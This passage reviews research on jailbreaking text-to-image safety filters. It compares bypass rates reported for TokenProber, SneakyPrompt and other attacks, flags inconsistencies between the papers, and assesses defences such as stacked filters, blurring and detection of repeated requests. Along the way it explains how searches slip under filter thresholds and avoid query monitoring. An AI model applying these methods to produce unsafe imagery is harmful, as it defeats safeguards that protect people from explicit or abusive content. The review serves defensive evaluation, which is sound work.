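Much of the gap comes from the definition of success. In the final version of the SneakyPrompt paper, Yang and colleagues count a prompt as a success if it passes the filter, and they measure separately how closely the images resemble unsafe ones. By their measure, TextFooler's success rate against Stable Diffusion's filter is 99%. It is 33% in the TokenProber paper, where two people had to confirm that the image was unsafe. In an earlier version of the SneakyPrompt paper, Yang and colleagues report the same rates but require the unsafe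 meaning to survive and divide by the total number of queries. A method that needs 9.5 queries per prompt can't score 100% under that definition, so the later one is probably closer to what they calculated.

False successes explain only part of the difference. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Text-Match, a third of the prompts that SneakyPrompt reported were false successes. If that share also holds for NSFW-200 alone, SneakyPrompt's confirmed rate of 0.36 means it reported success on about 54% of the seeds, still far from 100%. The seeds may explain some of the rest, since prompts that all five checkers block are likely to be harder than average. Yang and colleagues also divide by the number of adversarial prompts rather than the number of seeds, which may leave out searches that found no adversarial prompt. For example, SneakyPrompt stops searching when it would have to replace more than 30%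 of a prompt.

In January 2026, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argued in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which attack is stronger or which system is safer rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons or low-validity measurements". Comparing SneakyPrompt's published 100% with its later 0.33 would be an example. The TokenProber paper's own results are easier to compare because every method started from the same seeds and went through the same human check, but the methods still differed in their access to scores and perhaps in their number of attempts.

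SurrogatePrompt was at a greater disadvantage. Ba and colleagues designed it for Midjourney, where it succeeded in 88% of attempts to depict political figures in violent scenes and 54% of attempts at gory scenes. Wang and colleagues ran a reduced version in which Text-Match picked out the explicit words and GPT-3.5 supplied five replacements for each. The average of 0.10 is for this reduced version, which had far fewer options to try than a search with 60 rounds.

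### Inconsistencies and untested assumptions

Several of the paper's figures do not agree with each other or with earlier work:

- The abstract gives 324 seed prompts and the description of the experiment gives 325, which is the correct sum of the three groups.
- All five checkers supposedly blocked 132 prompts from NSFW-200, but Yang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's filter alone blocked only 126. Different settings or random noise could explain this.
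- SneakyPrompt's share of false successes is 66% in the introduction, 34% in two later passages and 0.49 in the results. The 34% is the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the 0.49 covers all three generators, and the 66% looks like the share of true successes, reported by mistake.
- Some averages in the text, such as 0.71 for TokenProber against 0.24 for the SneakyPrompt variant, cover only Stable Diffusion 1.4, although the text doesn't mention this.
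- SurrogatePrompt has the same 15 bypass rates on Lexica as on NSFW-200. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it affects both SurrogatePrompt's average and the advertised lead of 54 points.
- TokenProber supposedly beats every other method on all collections and checkers. On NSFW-200 with DreamLike and CLIP-Detector, it reaches 0.53, while SneakyPrompt reaches 0.62 and its variant 0.71. The variant's lead is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

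The authors list the surrogate, the human check, and their choice of checkers, prompts and settings as possible threats to the results. They used only one surrogate and left comparing it with others to future work.

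## What later studies show about filters, defences and live services

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of TokenProber, and the paper still has only one version, from May 2025. Later comparisons of attack methods include SneakyPrompt but not TokenProber. Readers can therefore use them to check the paper's low figures for SneakyPrompt, its explanation of why filters fail and its advice on repairing them, but not TokenProber's bypass rates.

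### SneakyPrompt in a larger benchmark

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,432 prompts for *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, in 14 categories ranging from explicit sexual content and bloodshed to copyrighted cartoon characters. They kept only prompts that had produced the intended unsafe image in a manual check. To compare attack methods, they drew 50 prompts from each category and ran them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 behind several filters. Their measure, the risk ratio, is the share of prompts for which at least one of two images is unsafe. A language model that can view images classifies them using a written description of what to look for, with 91.8% accuracy.

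The table gives the risk ratios. MMA-Diffusion is another attack method, and Q16 is an image classifier for inappropriate content in general.

| Filter | Unchanged prompts | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | Highest of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Text classifier | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| CLIP-based image detector | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
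| Q16 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| All four together | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

SneakyPrompt's 0.17 against the word list is close to what Wang and colleagues measured with the same generator (0.18, 0.08 and 0.36 on their three prompt collections) and far below the 1.00 in SneakyPrompt's own paper. The measures differ because the risk ratio also counts prompts that the filter never blocked. This makes little difference for the word list, which lets through only 2% of the unchanged prompts, but a large difference for the image detector, where SneakyPrompt adds just 0.04 to a ratio that is already 0.67 without the attack. On explicit sexual prompts, the kind this detector targets, SneakyPrompt raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.44.

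How the filters rank also depends on the attack. MMA-Diffusion does much better against the word list than against the text classifier, and SneakyPrompt does the opposite. TokenProber's ranking of its five checkers may hold only for TokenProber.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are easier to detect in prompts than in images. On the full collection, without any attack, the word list has a risk ratio of 0.12 and the text classifier 0.17, compared with 0.66 and 0.51 for the two image filters. But the researchers wrote the word list for these 14 categories, and it includes everyday words such as "dark", "store" and "bag". Blocking every prompt with one of those words would reject many harmless requests, which the risk ratio doesn't count.

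### Prompts that pass but produce harmless images

In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) give the name "filter-generator discrepancy" to the weakness that TokenProber exploits. They trace it to differences in how filters and generators represent a prompt. They don't cite TokenProber, so they seem to have reached this idea independently.

Their tests use 150 prompts (120 of them sexual), two text filters and three versions of Stable Diffusion. One filter is a DistilBERT classifier and the other is ShieldGemma, a language model that Google adapted for content moderation. Two automatic detectors, rather than people, checked the images. The detectors were Q16 and the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* on which TokenProber's surrogate is modelled.

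Prompts that passed the filter often did not produce an unsafe image. With ShieldGemma and Stable Diffusion 1.5, 33% of SneakyPrompt's prompts passed, but only 3% to 5% of all its prompts produced an unsafe image when the generator made one image per prompt. The detectors therefore classified the images from 84% to 90% of the passing prompts as harmless. With the DistilBERT filter, this share was about 60%. Both figures are higher than the 33% of false successes that Wang and colleagues found for SneakyPrompt with Text-Match and Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, automatic detectors miss some unsafe images, which inflates the share classified as harmless.

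Li and colleagues' own prompts passed ShieldGemma less often than the DistilBERT filter, 49% against 75%. Their results for other methods don't support their description of ShieldGemma as "consistently harder to bypass". SneakyPrompt's prompts passed both filters about equally often. MMA-Diffusion's passed ShieldGemma 32% of the time and the DistilBERT filter only 3%, and DACA's passed 59% and 34% of the time. A language model may be the better filter overall, but a developer who replaced a small classifier with one would block more prompts from some methods and fewer from others.

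The choice of generator mattered as well. Behind the DistilBERT filter, the same prompts from Li and colleagues produced unsafe images 43% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 25% with version 3.5 and 19% with SDXL, as judged by the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier on one image per prompt. Results from T2I-RiskyPrompt may explain why. Without any filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 turned 98% of explicit sexual prompts into unsafe images, compared with 71% for SDXL and 83% for Stable Diffusion 3. Over all 14 categories, however, the newer generators were riskier (0.82 and 0.92, against 0.79), perhaps because they follow instructions better. TokenProber's experiments used only older generators, so its bypass rates could be too high for sexual prompts on a newer model and too low for other kinds.

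### The authors' advice to filter builders

Wang and colleagues make two proposals. The first is to make checkers more robust in general, in particular by finding discrepant words and reducing their number. They don't describe or test a procedure for this. A developer could train a text classifier on pairs of prompts that differ only in a discrepant word, but in the ablation these words mattered little for Text-Classifier. They mattered much more for Stable Diffusion's own filter, so the evidence for the proposal is strongest there. But that filter checks only the image, so the training would have to use pairs of similar images, which is harder.

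The second proposal is to combine filters. A text filter would catch known explicit words, and an embedding-based method would catch unfamiliar terms with similar meanings. Wang and colleagues report no results for a combination, although they could have obtained some by counting the adversarial prompts that pass all five checkers.

T2I-RiskyPrompt provides some evidence for this. MMA-Diffusion has a risk ratio of 0.64 against the word list and 0.23 against the text classifier, but only 0.05 against all four filters together. The classifier catches much of what the list misses, as Wang and colleagues expected. Combining filters helps less when an attack does fairly well against each of them. The most successful method against all four has a risk ratio of 0.25, compared with 0.41 against the word list alone.

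Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, measured how stacking filters affects the bypass rate when prompts are not found by a directed search. They had a language model write 10,000 random paraphrases of prompts from NSFW-200 and counted those that passed every active filter with a CLIP score above 0.26. With a text filter alone, 12.3% qualified. Adding an image filter reduced this to 2.7%, and adding a filter that compares text and image reduced it to 0.4%.

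These rates show what a stack does to someone who guesses blindly. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For 60 attempts, the limit in the TokenProber experiments, this is almost 100% with one layer, 81% with two and 21% with three. The true figures would be lower because real prompts vary in difficulty. A CLIP score also doesn't show that an image is unsafe.

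A search that learns from its failures does much better than guessing. Wen and colleagues' attack succeeded in 74% to 99% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the built-in filter and one added filter. Like Yang and colleagues, they divide by the number of adversarial prompts, which can raise the rate. Such choices matter a lot, as the results for SneakyPrompt show. Wen and colleagues report a success rate of 52% to 64% for it against a word list and the built-in filter, while T2I-RiskyPrompt reports 0.17 against a word list alone. Some of Wen and colleagues' numbers also differ between text and table, for example 66.35% and 76.35% for the same result.

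Stacking filters also blocks more harmless prompts, an effect neither team measured. If one filter blocks 5% of harmless prompts and another blocks a different 5%, the two together block 10%. A developer can reduce these false blocks by loosening each filter's threshold, but that weakens the protection.

### Blind spots that filters share

Stacking filters helps only if they fail on different inputs. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) examines content that most filters were never designed to recognise. It contains 10,709 prompts for scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but have an insulting, political or religious meaning in one region. Native speakers confirmed these meanings. The benchmark also includes 2,648 control prompts whose harm is clear without local knowledge.

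In a subset of the regional prompts, 96.3% passed both the text filter and the image filter of five open generators. The control prompts passed 84% to 91% of the time, so most of the failure has nothing to do with culture. These filters miss nearly everything outside their narrow range, and regional meanings make the result somewhat worse. The pass rate also doesn't establish that each picture showed the intended detail.

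A separate test supports this. Jang and colleagues ran 1,680 prompts from an older safety benchmark through Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, and 93.3% passed. In the sexual category only 35.8% passed, which fits the list of concepts that Rando and colleagues recovered in 2022. Llama Guard 4, a language model for moderation, blocked 54.4% of the regional prompts and 50.5% of the controls. It was weakest on religious meanings, where it blocked 37.1%.

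TokenProber would not reveal this kind of failure, because it starts from prompts that the target already blocks. A developer needs collections like this one to find missing categories, and a method like TokenProber to test how stable the existing categories are.

### Editing the image instead of refusing

A search can aim just below the similarity thresholds in Stable Diffusion's filter, and every refusal tells the user that an attempt failed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, try to remove both weaknesses. Their system works in four steps:

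1. CLIP turns the prompt into an embedding, and a small trained network maps it into a space that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones more clearly.
2. The system finds the 11 nearest stored prompts in each group and summarises how close they are as d_mal and d_ben. A second network, q, turns these two numbers into a safety score, s = 1 / (1 + e^(−q(d_mal, d_ben))). Here a higher score means safer.
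3. If s falls below a cut-off, the system generates a provisional image that the user doesn't see. It adds noise to one patch at a time and measures how far the image's similarity to the retrieved harmful concepts drops. A large drop suggests that the patch contains the unsafe content.
4. It blurs those patches and returns the rest of the picture unchanged.

The system still has a cut-off, but the score depends on groups of both harmful and safe examples, so moving away from one harmful concept isn't enough to pass. The user also gets a picture either way and isn't told explicitly whether the request passed.

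On two sets of SneakyPrompt's adversarial prompts, the system removed 99.5% and 98.4% of the exposed body parts that an automatic detector counted in undefended images, while Stable Diffusion's own filter removed about 71%. The system had little effect on images from harmless prompts. On captions of everyday photographs, the CLIP score was 24.45, compared with 24.56 for the undefended generator, and a measure of visual difference did not change. Everyday captions are an easy test, however. Prompts about swimwear, medicine or classical sculpture would better show how often the system blurs something it shouldn't.

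Several other figures in *Disciplined Diffusion* are hard to reconcile with these results. In a test of the system's components, the complete system scores 92.8% instead of 99.5% on what seems to be the same set of prompts. The scorer flags 98% to 99% of SneakyPrompt's prompts, so blocking every flagged prompt should remove almost all the nudity, but the paper reports 74.5% for the version that does this. According to Stable Diffusion's filter, 14% to 24% of adversarial prompts still gave harmful images, depending on the cut-off and the prompt set. The paper also describes the last step as blurring, but says that its example pictures are not blurred and that one shows fully clothed people.

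The adversarial prompts came from earlier work against other filters, and none were found by a search adapted to this defence. A developer could run such a search with TokenProber, using the safety score directly. An outsider would not see the score but could still rate the returned pictures with a separate classifier, and a blurred patch would also be a clue.

### Hidden scores and repeated requests

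A service that hides its scores stops the published version of TokenProber but not other methods. SneakyPrompt doesn't need scores, and Li and colleagues prepared their prompts without sending the target any queries. On average across six combinations of filter and generator, 29% to 33% of those prompts produced at least one unsafe image out of four. Hiding scores makes a search harder, but it can't protect a filter that shares its weaknesses with public models.

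Much the same applies to detecting long runs of nearly identical requests. TokenProber and SneakyPrompt would both produce such runs, and Li and colleagues mention monitoring as a risk for query-based methods. Prompts prepared elsewhere would leave no such run. Wen and colleagues report that their attack needs only six queries per prompt, compared with up to 40 for SneakyPrompt, but from their explanation they seem to be counting assessments by their own language models.

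None of these studies tests a detector of repeated requests, so its benefit is unknown. It could also wrongly flag ordinary users, who change a prompt a word or two at a time until they like the picture.

### Tests of commercial services

Outsiders know little about the filters of commercial generators. Wen and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3, an older model, which they say describes safeguards before and during generation. Testers still can't list the individual filters or switch them off. Li and colleagues also treat the moderation of GPT-image-2, a newer OpenAI model, as unknown.

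On GPT-image-2, 82% of SneakyPrompt's prompts returned an image, but only 4% to 9% gave an unsafe one at the first attempt. The prompts from Li and colleagues returned an image 93% of the time and an unsafe one 22% of the time. The service may steer pictures towards something harmless, or prompts developed on Stable Diffusion may not convey the same content to a different generator. The images do match the original descriptions less closely than those from the open generators, with a CLIP similarity of 0.22 for SneakyPrompt, compared with 0.27 to 0.29.

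The sample was small, probably 45 prompts, because all the percentages are multiples of 1/45. On that basis, "4% to 9%" means two to four prompts. With four images per prompt, SneakyPrompt's rate was 11% according to one detector and 33% according to the other. The detector that gave 33% had given 4% with one image per prompt, which should rise to at most about 17% with four. Chance and the choice of detector have a large influence on these results.

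SneakyPrompt's published success rates on OpenAI's services have fallen over time. The rate was 57% on DALL·E 2, 21–26% on DALL·E 3 in tests by Wen and colleagues, and lower still on GPT-image-2. This may reflect better safeguards, but each team defined success differently and used different prompts.

The strongest attack on DALL·E 3 in the same tests succeeded in 39% to 49% of cases. When Wen and colleagues submitted its successful prompts again, only 22% to 25% produced another unsafe image. A developer therefore has to run each prompt several times to confirm a reported failure or check that a repair has worked.
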